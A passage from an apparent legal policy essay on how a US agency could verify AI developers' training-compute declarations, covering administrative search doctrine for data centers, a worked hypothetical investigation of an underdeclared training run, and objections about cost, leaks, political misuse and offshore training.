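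Today's data centers also fit poorly under the existing test for closely regulated businesses. The Tenth Circuit (2024) considered a Kansas law that required a licensed animal business to be ready for inspection within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The court declined to assume that the business was closely regulated and sent the case back for further analysis. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the main factors as the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of regulation, similar rules in other places and the potential threat. Data centers have no comparable history of warrantless inspections. PYMNTS reported that officials had shown interest in supply chain rules specifically for data centers but had not finalized any. Only the potential threat clearly helps the government's case, and it comes from particular models rather than the buildings.

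Most data centers also do ordinary work, such as storing hospital records and running websites. In *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, Hans (2018) argues that the administrative search doctrine does not support regulators' demands for large amounts of user data from companies like Uber and Airbnb. Cloud customers could make a similar objection if inspectors had unrestricted access to shared servers.

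*Burger* also requires the government to show that the regulation would not work without warrantless inspections. That would be hard to show, since inspections with a warrant can also be a surprise, and training clusters are too large to move quickly. The government would therefore probably fail to show it for data centers in general. It would have a better chance with a narrow group of licensed sites built mainly for training very large models, but even there a warrant takes so little effort to get that relying on the exception to the warrant requirement would be an unnecessary risk.

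### A worked investigation

Suppose Congress has required declarations for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a 30-day wait before release. The agency can issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) and second requests and apply for administrative warrants. Cloud providers send the agency their invoices for the largest customers. All the time intervals in this example are assumptions.

| Day | Step | What it could show |
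|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer declares 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, from 20,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilization | The figure to check; the 30-day wait begins |
| 3 | The agency compares the declaration with a cloud invoice for 75.6 million chip-hours | An average of 35,000 chips, not 20,000 |
| 4 | A preservation request and a CID go to the cloud provider, with court orders for detailed usage records and secrecy | Which chips were running, how they were connected and how much power they drew |
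| 4 | A CID goes to the chip seller | Whether the developer also owns chips |
| 14 | The cloud provider and the chip seller answer | Whether there is an innocent explanation |
| 16 | A second request goes to the developer, and the release hold continues | A sworn account of every chip-hour |
| 37 | The developer answers | How much of the gap it can explain |
| 44 | Two engineers testify, and the agency applies for a warrant the same day | Where the missing logs are |
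| 45 | Inspectors visit the developer's own building | The logs themselves, and any undeclared chips |
| 59 | The agency finishes its analysis | Whether the model crossed 10^26 |

The declared run leaves 32.4 million chip-hours unexplained. If about 26.2 million of those went into the model at the same speed and utilization, it would cross 10^26 FLOP. The developer can therefore establish that the model is under the threshold by showing that at least 6.2 million went elsewhere, but its declaration would still be wrong if the rest had gone into the model.

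The cloud provider's answer on day 14 could end the matter. If the site drew about 28 megawatts throughout, the extra 15,000 chips were probably rented but never used. If those chips had only slow connections to the others, they could have served customers but not contributed efficiently to the run. In either case, the agency might ask the developer one short question and let the release go ahead on day 30.

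Suppose instead that the provider reports a single cluster with fast connections, drawing about 49 megawatts for the whole 90 days. The chip seller says it sold no chips directly to the developer, so the rented cluster is probably most of the developer's compute, unless the developer bought or rented chips elsewhere. The agency then has good reason to doubt the declaration, but it can't tell which model the extra chips were training.

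The second request therefore asks the developer to assign every chip-hour to a project and to provide the logs. On day 37, the developer swears that the other 15,000 chips served customers and ran unrelated experiments. Its logs support this for only 4 million chip-hours. It says that it automatically deleted the other logs after 30 days and has no copies. If the remaining 28.4 million chip-hours went into the declared model, that model's total compute would be about 1.03 × 10^26.

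A visit becomes necessary on day 44, when an engineer testifies that the company kept backup logs on a storage system in its own building. The cloud provider has no copy of them, and the company has sworn that they don't exist. Another written demand would give someone time to delete the logs, and the company's lawyer heard the testimony, so the agency has to act that day. The company's false sworn answer may also be a crime. If officials now mainly want to prosecute, they should hand the case to the Justice Department, which could ask for a criminal warrant.

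The logs might show that the extra chips trained the declared model, which would put it over the threshold. They might also show that the chips trained something else, in which case the original figure was right and the developer kept poor records. The case is harder if the storage system is empty, and unless the statute deals with this, a developer would gain by deleting its logs. The simplest answer is to count unexplained chip-hours toward the declared model unless the developer shows otherwise. An honest developer could protect itself by keeping its logs for a year or two.

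In this example, the release is delayed by about a month. A merger review takes much longer, mainly because the agency has more than one question to answer. The delay could be far longer if the developer challenged the second request or the warrant in court, but its model would stay on hold in the meantime.

### Objections

The cost would fall mostly on large companies. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the example cluster for 90 days would cost about $151 million, and responding to a request as expensive as the average merger second request would add about 3%. Few declarations should lead to such a request. The greater danger is requiring everyone to file a long form, which the Texas court objected to in merger review. The first declaration could be a single page listing the chip count, dates, number format, utilization and training phases.

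Companies have reason to fear leaks, since spies would want a verifier's files. But a verifier needs much less information than a safety tester. Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency a model's weights, while a compute check needs only counts, logs and perhaps short fingerprints of the checkpoints. Inspectors could read the most sensitive logs on company premises. The June draft would exempt audit reports from public records requests and let developers set reasonable security rules for auditors. It would also bar governments from regulating a company using information the company had given the federal AI center for research and testing. A compute verifier could not work under that last rule, because it must be able to act on what it learns.

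Political misuse is harder to prevent. The FTC's demands to Media Matters show how officials can use a broad investigative power against a critic, and a secret demand to a cloud provider would be even harder to challenge. It would help if the agency sent the same questions to every developer above the filing threshold, chose sites under a published plan, told developers about secret demands within 90 days and published how many demands it issued each year. An administration could still write a seemingly neutral plan that singled out its opponents, but a judge could check the agency's conduct against these rules.

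A developer could also train its models abroad. It might still face compute rules there, since the EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one. The American duty to file could apply to any model released in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. Demands to American cloud companies and conditions on export licenses would still cover some training abroad. But American inspectors could not enter a foreign data center without the host country's consent. If a developer trained a model abroad on a non-American company's cloud and used it only internally, a US verifier might never learn that it existed.
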